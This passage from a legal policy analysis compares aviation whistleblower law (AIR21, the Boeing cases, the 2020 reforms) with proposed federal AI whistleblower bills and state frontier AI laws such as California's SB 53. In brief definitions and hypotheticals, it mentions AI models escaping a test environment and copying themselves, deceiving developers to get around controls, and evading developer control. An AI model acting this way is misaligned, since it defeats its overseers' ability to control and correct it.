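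AIR21 at the time would probably not have protected his proposal. One reason is that it was unclear whether the law covered Boeing at all, because the old text did not mention manufacturers and the Bombardier case had ended in a settlement. Some Boeing workers did use the law. Whistleblower Network News' *FAA Reauthorization Act Tweaks Airline Safety Whistleblower Protections* notes that John Barnett, another Boeing whistleblower, was seven years into an AIR21 case when he died in 2024, so his claim must have begun under the old wording. But a pending claim did not settle whether the law applied to manufacturers.

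Even if it did, Ewbank was asking Boeing to add something the FAA did not require, so his proposal did not involve a violation. If Boeing had fired him in 2014 for pressing the point, he would have been in the same position as the exhausted mechanic.

His 2019 complaint was stronger because it also alleged that Boeing had hidden data on in-flight safety incidents from the European aviation regulator. AIR21 concerns FAA rules and American law, so he would still have needed to reasonably believe that Boeing had also broken one of those, for example by withholding the same data from the FAA. He would also have needed to face retaliation. He described a fear of it, and still worked at Boeing when he wrote to the Senate.

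### Ed Pierson and the Renton factory

Ed Pierson, who had spent 30 years in the US Navy, was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the MAX. In 2018 Boeing was raising production of the 737 from 47 to 52 aircraft a month while parts were arriving late. In *Statement of Edward F. Pierson* (2019), he reported that the number of jobs behind schedule rose to more than ten times the normal level, overtime more than doubled, and recorded quality problems increased by over 30 percent. Many of these problems involved electrical wiring.

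On June 9, 2018, Pierson emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 program. He wrote that the workforce was exhausted and that schedule pressure was leading employees to be "either deliberately or unconsciously circumventing established processes". He asked Campbell to stop the production line until workers could safely finish the aircraft already waiting outside. Campbell replied that quality came before schedule but did not stop the line. They met five weeks later. When Pierson said that the military would halt operations over smaller problems, Campbell answered, by Pierson's account, "The military isn't a profit-making organization." Pierson took early retirement on August 1.

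After the Lion Air crash he tried again, writing to Boeing's chief executive in December 2018 and then speaking to the company's lawyers. One of them told him in February 2019 that Boeing had seen nothing to suggest "embedded quality or safety issues". He wrote to the board on February 19, less than three weeks before the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed.

He then went to the government. The National Transportation Safety Board interviewed him but told him his concerns about the factory were outside its work on the crashes. The FAA treated his letter as a report to its safety hotline. In December 2019 he testified to the House committee. At the same hearing the FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, said the agency was looking into conditions at Renton, according to AVweb's *Whistleblower Testifies On Unsafe Conditions At Boeing 737 Factory*.

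Pierson suspected that the factory's problems had contributed to the crashes, and asked why new sensors on new aircraft had failed. The evidence for his suspicion is mixed. Boeing's tests confirmed that the original sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was faulty, but a mechanic had replaced it the day before the crash with a refurbished one, and the replacement gave MCAS false readings. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported Pierson's suspicion without adopting it as a finding.

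His email combined the two complaints that the hypothetical mechanic made separately. The complaint about exhaustion alleged no violation, because the FAA's rest rule for maintenance workers applies to airlines, not factories. The complaint about employees bypassing established processes probably did allege one. Boeing builds aircraft under an FAA production certificate and must meet its requirements, as the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Majority Staff Background Memo* (2024) explains. A manager who reports that workers are skipping approved steps is therefore close to alleging a breach of FAA rules, even if he doesn't mention the certificate.

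If Boeing had fired Pierson for the email, he would have had a reasonable claim, provided he could show that AIR21 covered a manufacturer. But Boeing did not fire him. OSHA treats quitting as dismissal when an employer makes conditions intolerable because of a protected report, but Pierson left because Boeing was not acting on his warnings. AIR21 does not require an employer to act on a warning, and it gives a worker no claim if the employer merely ignores one.

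### What Congress changed in 2020

In December 2020, three months after the committee's report, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act as part of a large spending law. Section 118 of the act replaced subsection (a) of AIR21. These are the main differences between the old text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, and the current text.

| | Before the 2020 Act | Now |
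|---|---|---|
| Employers | Airlines, their contractors and subcontractors | Airlines and certified manufacturers, with their contractors, subcontractors and suppliers |
| Contractors | Companies doing safety-sensitive work for an airline | Also those doing safety-sensitive design or production work for a manufacturer |
| Federal laws covered, besides FAA rules | Those on "air carrier safety" | Those on "aviation safety" |
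| What the report must concern | A violation or alleged violation | A violation or alleged violation |

The new list of employers removed the doubt about whether the law covered Boeing. The change to "aviation safety" mattered less, because both versions also cover violations of any FAA order, regulation or standard. It mainly affects federal laws about how companies design and build aircraft, which might not have counted as airline safety laws.

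After House investigators had argued that a compliant aircraft could be deadly, and after the press had reported Ewbank's story, Congress kept the rule-based test and did not extend protection to reports of danger alone. It did add to the rules that a manufacturer can break. Under the current text, a complaint based on Ewbank's 2014 proposal would fare no better, except that it could no longer fail on the ground that Boeing was not an airline.

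### Disclosure duties

Section 105 of the Act covers the kind of information that Boeing withheld. Manufacturers of large airliners must now give the FAA details of any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. They must also report any failure or operating condition they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic, and any relevant information they discover later. The flight manual must describe these systems and what pilots should do if one fails. A company that knowingly withholds the information can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

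In 2012 an engineer who complained that Boeing was keeping the result of the ten-second simulator test from the FAA had no disclosure rule to cite. Congress has since made it illegal to hide such a danger. An engineer who made the same complaint today could allege a breach of section 105, and AIR21 would protect him if his belief was reasonable.

The duty to disclose under Section 105 still leaves gaps. It covers conditions that the company expects to be hazardous or catastrophic, so a company that sincerely judges a failure to be minor may have nothing to report. Boeing's mistake over MCAS was partly of this kind, because it did not classify the software as critical to safety. An engineer who thought the classification was wrong would have to argue that the company had broken the rules for assessing failures. Section 105 also does not require anyone to fix the problem. A manufacturer that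 sends the FAA an alarming test result has met its duty to disclose, and a worker who thinks the aircraft should not fly would have to point to another rule.

### Safety management systems

Section 102 of the Act went further and required the FAA to make manufacturers adopt safety management systems, which airlines already had to have. The FAA's 2024 rule applies to companies that hold certificates both to design and to build an aircraft. These companies must look for hazards, assess how likely and how serious the harm would be, and control any risk they judge unacceptable. They must also check that the controls work and give employees a confidential way to report hazards without reprisal.

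No FAA regulation limits factory workers' overtime, but the exhaustion Pierson complained about is a hazard when it leads to mistakes on aircraft. If a manager reported such exhaustion and Boeing never assessed it, Boeing could be breaking the FAA's rule on safety management. AIR21 would protect the manager if he then reported that failure, because he would be alleging a violation. He would have to show that he reasonably believed Boeing had skipped a required assessment, but not that the overtime was illegal.

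This protection depends on the order of events. A first email about exhaustion does not allege a violation, because the company has not had a chance to deal with the problem. If Boeing fired the manager that afternoon, he could argue that it had breached its duty to let employees report hazards without reprisal, and the FAA might take action. His own claim under AIR21 would be weaker, since the statute protects people who report violations and he had reported only a hazard. If Boeing ignored him for a month and fired him after he complained about the delay, he would have a much better case. A worker can protect himself by stating in the first email that he believes the company has already failed to look for the hazard, provided he has good reason to think so.

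The duty also ends once the company has made a decision. A safety management system requires a manufacturer to assess a risk but leaves the manufacturer much of the judgment about what is acceptable. If Boeing studied the overtime, recorded that extra inspections made the risk acceptable and carried them out, a manager who disagreed would have no violation to report unless the assessment was so poor that it broke the rule. Ewbank's managers considered and rejected synthetic airspeed three times. Under the 2024 rule they would have had to weigh the safety risk as well as the cost, and he could have complained if they had not. If they had assessed the risk properly and still said no, AIR21 would not have protected him for continuing to object.

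## What would the federal AI bills protect that AIR21 does not?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Congress has not passed, would protect reports of violations of federal law, as AIR21 does. It would also protect reports that a company has failed to deal with a serious danger, and reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, even if no rule covers either one. An AI researcher in Ewbank's position, still objecting to a risk after his managers had considered it and said no, might therefore have a claim. The other frontier AI bills of 2026 mostly create duties for developers, and at least one has no whistleblower protections for the developers' employees.

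### Breaches of federal law

The bill defines its main term, "AI violation", in two parts, one based on rules and one on danger. The rule-based part covers any breach of a federal statute or regulation in connection with developing, deploying or using AI, even if that law does not concern safety. An employee could report securities fraud, an illegal export or a privacy breach, whereas AIR21 covers only FAA rules and other federal law on aviation safety.

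This part is less useful to someone worried about a dangerous model, because few federal rules govern AI safety. It also leaves out "standards", the word in AIR21 that lets a mechanic cite an airline's maintenance manual, so a breach of an AI developer's own safety plan would not count by itself. An employee might argue that a company ignoring its published plan has deceived investors or customers, which federal law forbids, but she would have to present a safety problem as fraud.

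Reports of state-law violations are another gap. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) concluded in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill already meets most of the requirements for strong AI whistleblower legislation, but could leave some employees unprotected, including those who report violations of state AI law. An employee who knows only that her company has broken a California rule would have to rely on the danger-based part instead.

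### Failure to respond to a danger

The danger-based part covers "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. AIR21 has no equivalent provision. LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law, put this first among the bill's merits because it fills a significant gap in existing law.

The employee in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case, who reported weak safeguards on a model that could plan cyberattacks, would have a good claim under the bill. She could argue that the safeguards were not an appropriate response to the danger, without citing a law that required specific safeguards. She would not have to prove she was right, because the bill protects reports of anything a worker "reasonably believes" to be an AI violation. AIR21's text does not include that standard, so the Administrative Review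 Board had to supply it.

The danger does not have to be catastrophic, since the definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive who was dismissed by OpenAI in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI gave a different reason for the dismissal, which she disputes. The bill could cover a warning like hers, about harm to individual children, if the danger was substantial and specific enough.

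The bill may not protect a first warning, because it protects information about a failure to respond, and a company that has only just heard of a danger may not have failed yet. Suppose a researcher finds on Monday that a model can help design a pathogen, tells her supervisor that afternoon and is fired on Tuesday. Firing her was a bad response, but it came after her report, so the report can't have been about it. She would have to argue that the company had already failed, perhaps by skipping a test that would have found the danger months earlier. As with a Boeing manager's first email about exhausted workers, she could avoid this difficulty by stating in her first report what the company should already have done.

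### Security lapses

The bill also protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability", which it defines as any failure or lapse in security that "could potentially allow" someone, including a foreign entity, to acquire emerging AI technology "by theft or other means". The report is protected even if nothing has been stolen and the company has broken no rule. An engineer could report, for example, that too many contractors can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Under AIR21, an aviation worker who reports lax security has to connect it to a violation.

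Technology counts as "emerging" if it matches or exceeds the state of the art at the time of the lapse. A model that qualified last year may not qualify now, even if it is still dangerous in the wrong hands. An employee worried about an older model would have to rely on the danger-based part of "AI violation" and its reference to national security.

The wording creates two other limits. An employee who thinks it reckless for a company to publish a model's weights could not call the release a security vulnerability, because deliberate publication is not a lapse in security. The lapse must also be one that could let a *person* acquire the technology. If a model got out of its test environment and copied itself elsewhere, an employee would have to show that the same weakness could have let a person obtain it, or else argue that the company had failed to respond to a danger.

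### Workers and employers

AIR21 protects employees of aviation companies, while the AI bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. AIR21 does not mention former workers, although the Pegasus case shows that OSHA will use it to help someone whose old employer damages his record. The AI bill also forbids retaliation in the terms of "post-employment," so a company could not legally take back a former researcher's vested equity for testifying to Congress.

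The AI bill's definition of an employer covers any person engaged in commerce who pays the worker for work, so it includes hospitals, banks, trucking companies and airlines that use AI as well as the companies that develop it. The mechanic who complained about an exhausting but legal night schedule had no claim under AIR21. If the airline had used machine learning software to draw up the schedule, she might have one under the AI bill, because she would be reporting a danger from the use of AI. The airline could reply that the bill excludes any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it, such as a word processor or a map application. She would then have to show that airline scheduling software is more specialized than that.

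The bill protects a self-employed evaluator from the developer that hires him because he is an independent contractor. An evaluator employed by an outside testing firm has less protection, although he may know a model's dangers better than most of the developer's own staff. The firm pays him, so the developer is not his employer under the definition. If he reports a danger and the developer has him removed from the project, he may have a claim only against the firm, which may have had little choice. Gitau and colleagues name evaluators contracted to test frontier models as another group the bill could miss.

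### Who may receive a report

Under the bill, a worker could report to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. It is unclear whether AIR21 covers reports to Congress. The bill does not limit the agencies to federal ones, so a report to a state attorney general could be protected if its content qualified, whereas AIR21 does not cover reports to state officials.

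The AI bills protect a report made inside the company only if it goes to a supervisor or to someone the worker reasonably believes can investigate or address the problem. AIR21 requires only that the information reach the employer. Under the bills, an AI researcher who posted a warning in a large staff chat would probably be protected if someone with that authority was in it, but one who told only colleagues at her own level would not.

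The bill does not cover reports to journalists, the public or independent safety organizations, so it gives the signers of the 2024 open letter only part of what they wanted. It creates no anonymous channel for reports, and their contracts would still govern public criticism and the publication of confidential information.

Under subsection (c), no contract or policy can waive the rights the bill creates. Had it been law in 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo could have signed OpenAI's exit agreement, kept his equity and still taken his concerns to Congress. He could not safely have criticized the company in public, which the agreement also forbade. He in fact refused to sign. If OpenAI had then canceled his equity, he would have had to show that it did so because of a protected report, since refusing to sign is not providing information to anyone. As under AIR21, a researcher could not get an agreement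 struck down without first showing retaliation.

### Protections that only AIR21 has

In some respects an airline mechanic would still be better off than an AI researcher. AIR21 protects a worker who is about to make a report, if the employer knows, and a worker who has someone else make it. The AI bill protects acts done "in providing information". If a company learned that a researcher planned to send a letter to the Senate and fired her the day before, it could argue that she had not provided any information. A judge might well reject that argument, but AIR21's wording rules it out. If the researcher had already raised the problem with a supervisor, she could rely on that report.

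Neither the AI bill nor AIR21 mentions refusing to work, but OSHA treats some refusals as protected under AIR21. The Labor Department could likewise protect a researcher who refused to sign off on a model, though she would have to connect her refusal to a violation, a security lapse or a failure to respond to a danger.

The AI bill omits one AIR21 restriction, the exclusion of workers who deliberately cause a violation on their own initiative. Under the bill, an engineer who switched off a safeguard and then reported that it was off would not automatically lose his claim, but the company could probably show that it would have fired him for the sabotage anyway.

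### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a much larger bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which covers frontier developers, the workforce, cybersecurity and research. Section 113 of the June 2, 2026 discussion draft protects whistleblowers. Most of it follows the AI Whistleblower Protection Act almost word for word, including who can receive reports, the procedure borrowed from AIR21 and the ban on waivers. But its definition of "AI violation" covers only violations of federal law related to AI, with no danger-based part, and the draft has no category for security vulnerabilities.

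The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes section 113 as protecting people who lawfully report "a violation of federal AI law". The section's text also protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under paragraphs (8) and (9) of section 2302(b) of title 5, which protect government employees who blow the whistle. Paragraph (8) covers disclosures of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, gross mismanagement, or a violation of any law. Paragraph (9) covers, among other things, refusing an order that would require breaking the law.

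If the cross-reference works, an AI researcher would get roughly the protection a government scientist has. That protection would be broader than the AI Whistleblower Protection Act's in one way, because government employees can report a danger without alleging that anyone failed to respond to it. The researcher fired on Tuesday for a warning made on Monday would have a straightforward claim. Because paragraph (8) refers to "any" law, the draft might also cover reports that a company had broken a state AI law.

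A company would argue that section 2302 protects only people who work for the government or apply to, so no disclosure by a private researcher could be "under" that section. The researcher would answer that this reading gives the phrase almost no effect in a section about private employers, and courts try to avoid reading a law in a way that makes some of its words useless. Her argument is probably the better one, but the official summary would help the company, since nothing in it suggests that Congress meant to protect anything except reports of violations. A drafter could settle the question by writing the danger-based wording directly into section 113.

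The draft would also add federal requirements for developers, giving employees more violations to report. Section 111 would require companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the most capable models to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Ignoring the plan would violate federal law, so an AI researcher could cite the page of the framework that her company had disregarded, much as a mechanic cites the manual. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life was in immediate danger, and an employee who saw her company hide an incident could report that violation. Congress similarly required aircraft manufacturers in 2020 to disclose what they knew about hazardous systems.

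The new rules would still not cover some disputes about danger. Section 112 would require each large developer to hire licensed auditors, called independent verification organizations, to judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. A developer would face penalties for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records from one, but the draft has no penalty for a bad assessment. An employee who agreed with a bad assessment could not cite the assessment itself as a violation.

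Sections 111 and 112 would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, while section 113 has no expiry date. In the fourth year, employees might still have the right to report violations of federal AI law after that law's main duties had lapsed. The cross-reference to danger would then be the most valuable part of section 113.

This is how AIR21 compares with the two texts.

| | AIR21 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Great American AI Act draft, section 113 |
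|---|---|---|---|
| Employers | Airlines and certified manufacturers, with their contractors, subcontractors and suppliers | Any business that pays the worker | Any business that pays the worker |
| Workers | Employees | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Broken rules | FAA orders, regulations and standards; other federal law on aviation safety | Any federal law, if the breach relates to AI | Any federal law, if the breach relates to AI |
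| Danger with no broken rule | No | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Probably, by reference to the law on government employees |
| Security lapse with no broken rule | No | Yes, for state-of-the-art AI | Only if it is also a danger |
| Reasonable mistakes | Protected, under the Board's decisions | Protected, in the text | Protected, in the text |
| Recipients in government | Federal government | Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement, members and committees of Congress | Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement, members and committees of Congress |
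| Recipients at the company | The employer | A supervisor or someone able to investigate or act | A supervisor or someone able to investigate or act |
| Press and public | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Report not yet made | Yes, if the employer knows it is coming | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Refusal to work | Yes, according to OSHA | Not mentioned | Probably, if the order would break the law |
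| Worker who caused the violation on purpose | Excluded | No exclusion | No exclusion |

### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, seven weeks after the draft appeared, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its frontier AI provisions as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with four other members from both parties. They left out section 113, so the FRONTIER Act alone would give a developer's employees no remedy if their company punished them. Obernolte may still support whistleblower protection, since he was already the lead House sponsor of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

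The FRONTIER Act has no clause against retaliation, even in Sections 4 and 5, on reporting and audits, where one would most naturally go. Section 4 would have the Commerce Department set up a way for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident confidentially. An employee could use it, and the department would have to restrict access to her report. The department would have to review every report from a developer but could choose whether to review one from the public. If her employer found out she had sent a report, the Act would not stop the company from firing her.

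The public channel also mostly covers events that have already happened. A critical safety incident means unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, or a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A researcher who expects a model to be dangerous after release has no incident to report. The bill provides a second channel for reports on catastrophic risk, but only large developers can use it. The Commerce Department would receive a company's own assessment of its future risks every three months but would have no matching channel for employees who disagreed with it.

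The FRONTIER Act would give outside auditors access to a large developer's records and personnel, so an auditor might interview a worried engineer. Nothing in sections 4 or 5 protects what she tells the auditor. Even the AI Whistleblower Protection Act might not help, because a private auditor is neither a government agency nor someone who works for her employer in the ordinary sense. AIR21 protects workers who "caused" information to reach the government, which would help here because auditors report to the Commerce Department, but the AI bills did not copy that phrase. She could repeat what she told the auditor to a supervisor or a regulator and rely on that report for protection.

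Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if its developer had broken no rule. The Act thus uses a danger-based test for the government's own powers, and an employee may well be the person who knows that a model meets it.

The two bills would protect workers much better together. The FRONTIER Act, like the earlier draft, would require large developers to follow their own published frameworks, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who reported violations. Developers could still rewrite their frameworks, as long as they met the Commerce Department's minimum requirements and published a justification within 30 days of any major change. A worker who objected to a weaker framework would again have to argue that it was dangerous.

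### Three bills from late 2026

By December 2026 Congress had three newer proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act.

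Hashim and colleagues do not mention whistleblowers in their comparison. Neither does *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announced the SAFE AI Act's safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties. These omissions are weak evidence about what the bills contain, since the summary of the Great American AI Act left out the most important words of its whistleblower section.

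Whatever their retaliation provisions, the three bills would give workers very different rules to cite. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. An employee who learned that her company had skipped approval, or had misled the government to get it, would have an obvious violation to report. The SAFE AI Act would add government safety standards and let the regulator require limits on how fast a developer's capabilities grow. A researcher whose company ignored such a limit could report a breach of federal law, whereas today she could only say that the company was moving too fast. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so a test that protects only reports of rule violations would cover fewer of these disputes.

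The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the other two rely on private verification organizations. If the AI Whistleblower Protection Act also became law, an employee who raised a concern with a government evaluator would probably be reporting to a regulatory official, but one who raised it with a private verifier might not be.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Until then, a law that protected only reports of rule violations would cover few warnings about AI safety. Employees would have to rely on protection for reporting dangers, if Congress had provided it.

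### What Congress had passed by December 2026

None of these bills was law at the start of December 2026. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the same day. The Great American AI Act was a discussion draft, which has no legal standing until a member introduces it. In the House, none of the eleven bills covered in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026). One of them, apparently the FRONTIER Act, would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI.

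Grassley and Coons's amendment to the defense bill, SA 6115, was a way to bypass the committees. Its protections were nearly identical to those of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, so it would have much the same advantages over AIR21. AIR21 and its 2020 revision also became law as parts of larger bills. But an amendment may never get a vote, and negotiators for the two chambers can remove what one of them has added. Congress was still working on the defense bill in early December, so the amendment had not become law either.

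Protecting whistleblowers has not been the main concern of groups that want AI legislation. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI 2026). The letter cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" among the reasons for Congress to act. Its minimum demands were binding government safety standards, independent evaluations and respect for stronger state laws. It listed whistleblower protections among other measures that deserved attention.

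Another bill could protect AI workers without mentioning AI. On October 9, 2026, Trahan and Representatives Jan Schakowsky and Tom Kean introduced a bill to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at current or former workplaces under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction. The commission polices unfair and deceptive practices across most of the economy, so the bill would probably cover the large AI companies. Schakowsky's office timed its announcement, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), to a film about Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents. An AI researcher could use such a law most easily if her company had misled the public about a model's safety.

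The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. Grassley and Obernolte would then have to reintroduce their whistleblower bill, unless the amendment becomes law through the defense bill first.

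## What do state frontier AI laws protect?

While Congress debated its bills, three states passed frontier AI laws with nearly identical definitions. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws will take effect on January 1, 2027. California and Illinois forbid developers to punish certain employees who warn of a catastrophic risk, but New York's law does not protect employees. All three states also have general whistleblower laws, and those in New York and Illinois cover dangers that SB 53 does not.

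The frontier laws apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue face the heaviest duties. Which companies qualify is not always clear. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, but Anthropic had already written to the California legislature as a company that SB 53 would govern.

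### The two kinds of report under SB 53

SB 53 added a whistleblower chapter to the California Labor Code. Its main section, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), protects covered employees who report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules. Employees must have "reasonable cause to believe" what they report, which is close to the reasonable belief standard under AIR21.

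California protects a report of the danger itself, which is a simpler test than the one in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The researcher whose company fired her on Tuesday for warning it on Monday about a pathogen would not have to argue that the company had already failed to act.

The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, though, and the definition in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) has several conditions. The risk must be foreseeable and material. It must be a risk that a developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a foundation model, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data.) The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

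- provides expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is already public and from lawful activity by the federal government. It also excludes harm that a model causes together with other software if the model's contribution was not material.

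These conditions rule out some serious warnings. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, nor would a risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. The harm from a new model is hard to estimate, so the institute worries that employees will stay silent if they are unsure whether the harm could pass the threshold. Employees do not have to prove the size of the harm, but they need some basis for thinking it could be that large.

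Misuse by humans counts only when it involves one of the listed weapons. The cyberattacks in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case would fall outside the definition, however much damage they did, because a human would be directing them. If the model helped the attacker make a nerve agent, the risk could qualify, because the weapons category does not require the model to act on its own.

### Covered employees and everyone else

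A covered employee is "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and unauthorized access to a model's weights that leads to injury or property loss. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a broad reading would cover anyone who works on information security, because they help keep the weights safe. A narrow reading would cover only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophic risk. The institute thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety probably qualify, but a court may have to decide.

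AIR21 protects workers at covered employers whatever their job. The Eastern Airlines flight attendant who suspected damage after a hard landing was not responsible for inspecting the fuselage. A product engineer at an AI company who came across an alarming test result by accident would be in a similar position, and SB 53 might not protect her if she warned someone about it.

The engineer would still be protected if she reported that her company had hidden a critical safety incident or broken SB 53 in some other way. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, protects every employee who has reasonable cause to believe that she is reporting a violation of law, and SB 53 expressly leaves it in place. But section 1102.5 does not protect reports of danger alone. If the company had followed every rule and the model still seemed dangerous to her, she would be protected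 only if she were a covered employee under SB 53.

Neither California law covers contractors, although developers often use them to test models for dangerous behavior. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court that he is an employee. Outside evaluation firms have no protection from retaliation for making a report or helping a government investigation. Unlike the European Union's whistleblower directive, SB 53 also does not protect whistleblowers' relatives, and the institute notes that spouses in the Bay Area often both work in AI.

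### Recipients, contracts and the anonymous channel

A covered employee in California may take either kind of report to the state Attorney General, a "federal authority," someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. SB 53 does not define "federal authority," and the Institute for Law & AI doubts that the term includes members of Congress. A report to a company lawyer who neither manages her nor works on safety risks might not be protected. SB 53 does not protect reports to the press or the public, even when the danger is imminent.

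Companies must report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services, but an employee who warns that office of a danger is not protected. She is protected if she reports a violation of law there, because section 1102.5 covers reports to any government agency. This gap could matter because the Attorney General, who can receive protected warnings of danger, has no clear mandate to act on them when no one has broken the law.

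SB 53 is stronger than AIR21 on gag rules. A frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract or policy that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. The pilot in the *NetJets* case had to prove retaliation before he could get a policy struck down. In California, the contract itself is illegal, and a covered employee can ask a court for an injunction by showing reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, apparently even before the company enforces the contract. The ban covers only protected reports, so a company could still ask a departing researcher to promise not to criticize it in public.

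Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, either through notices at work or in writing every year. Large developers must run an internal process for anonymous reports and send each person who reports a monthly update on the investigation. They must also share reports and responses each quarter with officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses. This process provides part of what signers of the 2024 open letter requested, which was an anonymous channel that also reached outside the company.

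An employee can use SB 53's anonymous reporting channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a violation, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief. The Institute for Law & AI notes that an employee could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished her. The company may well be able to identify her because so few people can use the channel, and SB 53 does not forbid it to try.

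If a covered employee sues, the burdens of proof are the same as under AIR21. The Institute for Law & AI considers the state's fine of up to $10,000 too small to deter a company with $500 million in revenue, but expects damages from a lawsuit to be a stronger deterrent. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes SB 53 for lacking proper remedies and a deadline for claims. It is right that section 1107.1 mentions no deadline, but its criticism of the remedies is less fair, since the section provides for injunctions and attorney's fees and leaves the remedies in other laws available.

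### The late amendments to SB 53

California's legislators narrowed the bill shortly before they passed it. Amendments made by September 5, 2025 removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an Assembly analysis (California Legislature, *Senate Third Reading*, 2025). They also limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm, dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty for developers from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late changes had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

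In his statement for the Assembly analysis, state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, presented the whistleblower section as one of its main achievements and argued that the bill showed "that safety does not stifle success." He did not defend the removal of contractors. Anthropic praised the bill's "clear whistleblower protections" in its letter of support.

Three industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, still thought the section went too far. They argued that existing laws cover only reports of illegal acts so that everyone knows which reports qualify, whereas researchers often disagree about what is risky. They also mistakenly cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers fraud and securities violations, as already protecting reports of danger to public health. Their wider argument would leave California employees with section 1102.5, which does not help anyone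 whose employer has done something dangerous but legal.

### New York's RAISE Act and Labor Law

New York's frontier law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, originally had a whistleblower section. State senator Gounardes's March 2025 bill, *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), protected employees who reported an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm "regardless of the employer's compliance with applicable law." Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The bill counted contractors, unpaid advisers who worked on these risks and corporate officers as employees. Employees could report only to the developer or the state attorney general.

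The legislature removed the section before passing the bill in June 2025, so the amended *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) had no employee protection when the governor signed it that December. She had negotiated further changes with legislators and signed them into law on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The resulting text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, completely replaced the earlier law and did not restore the section.

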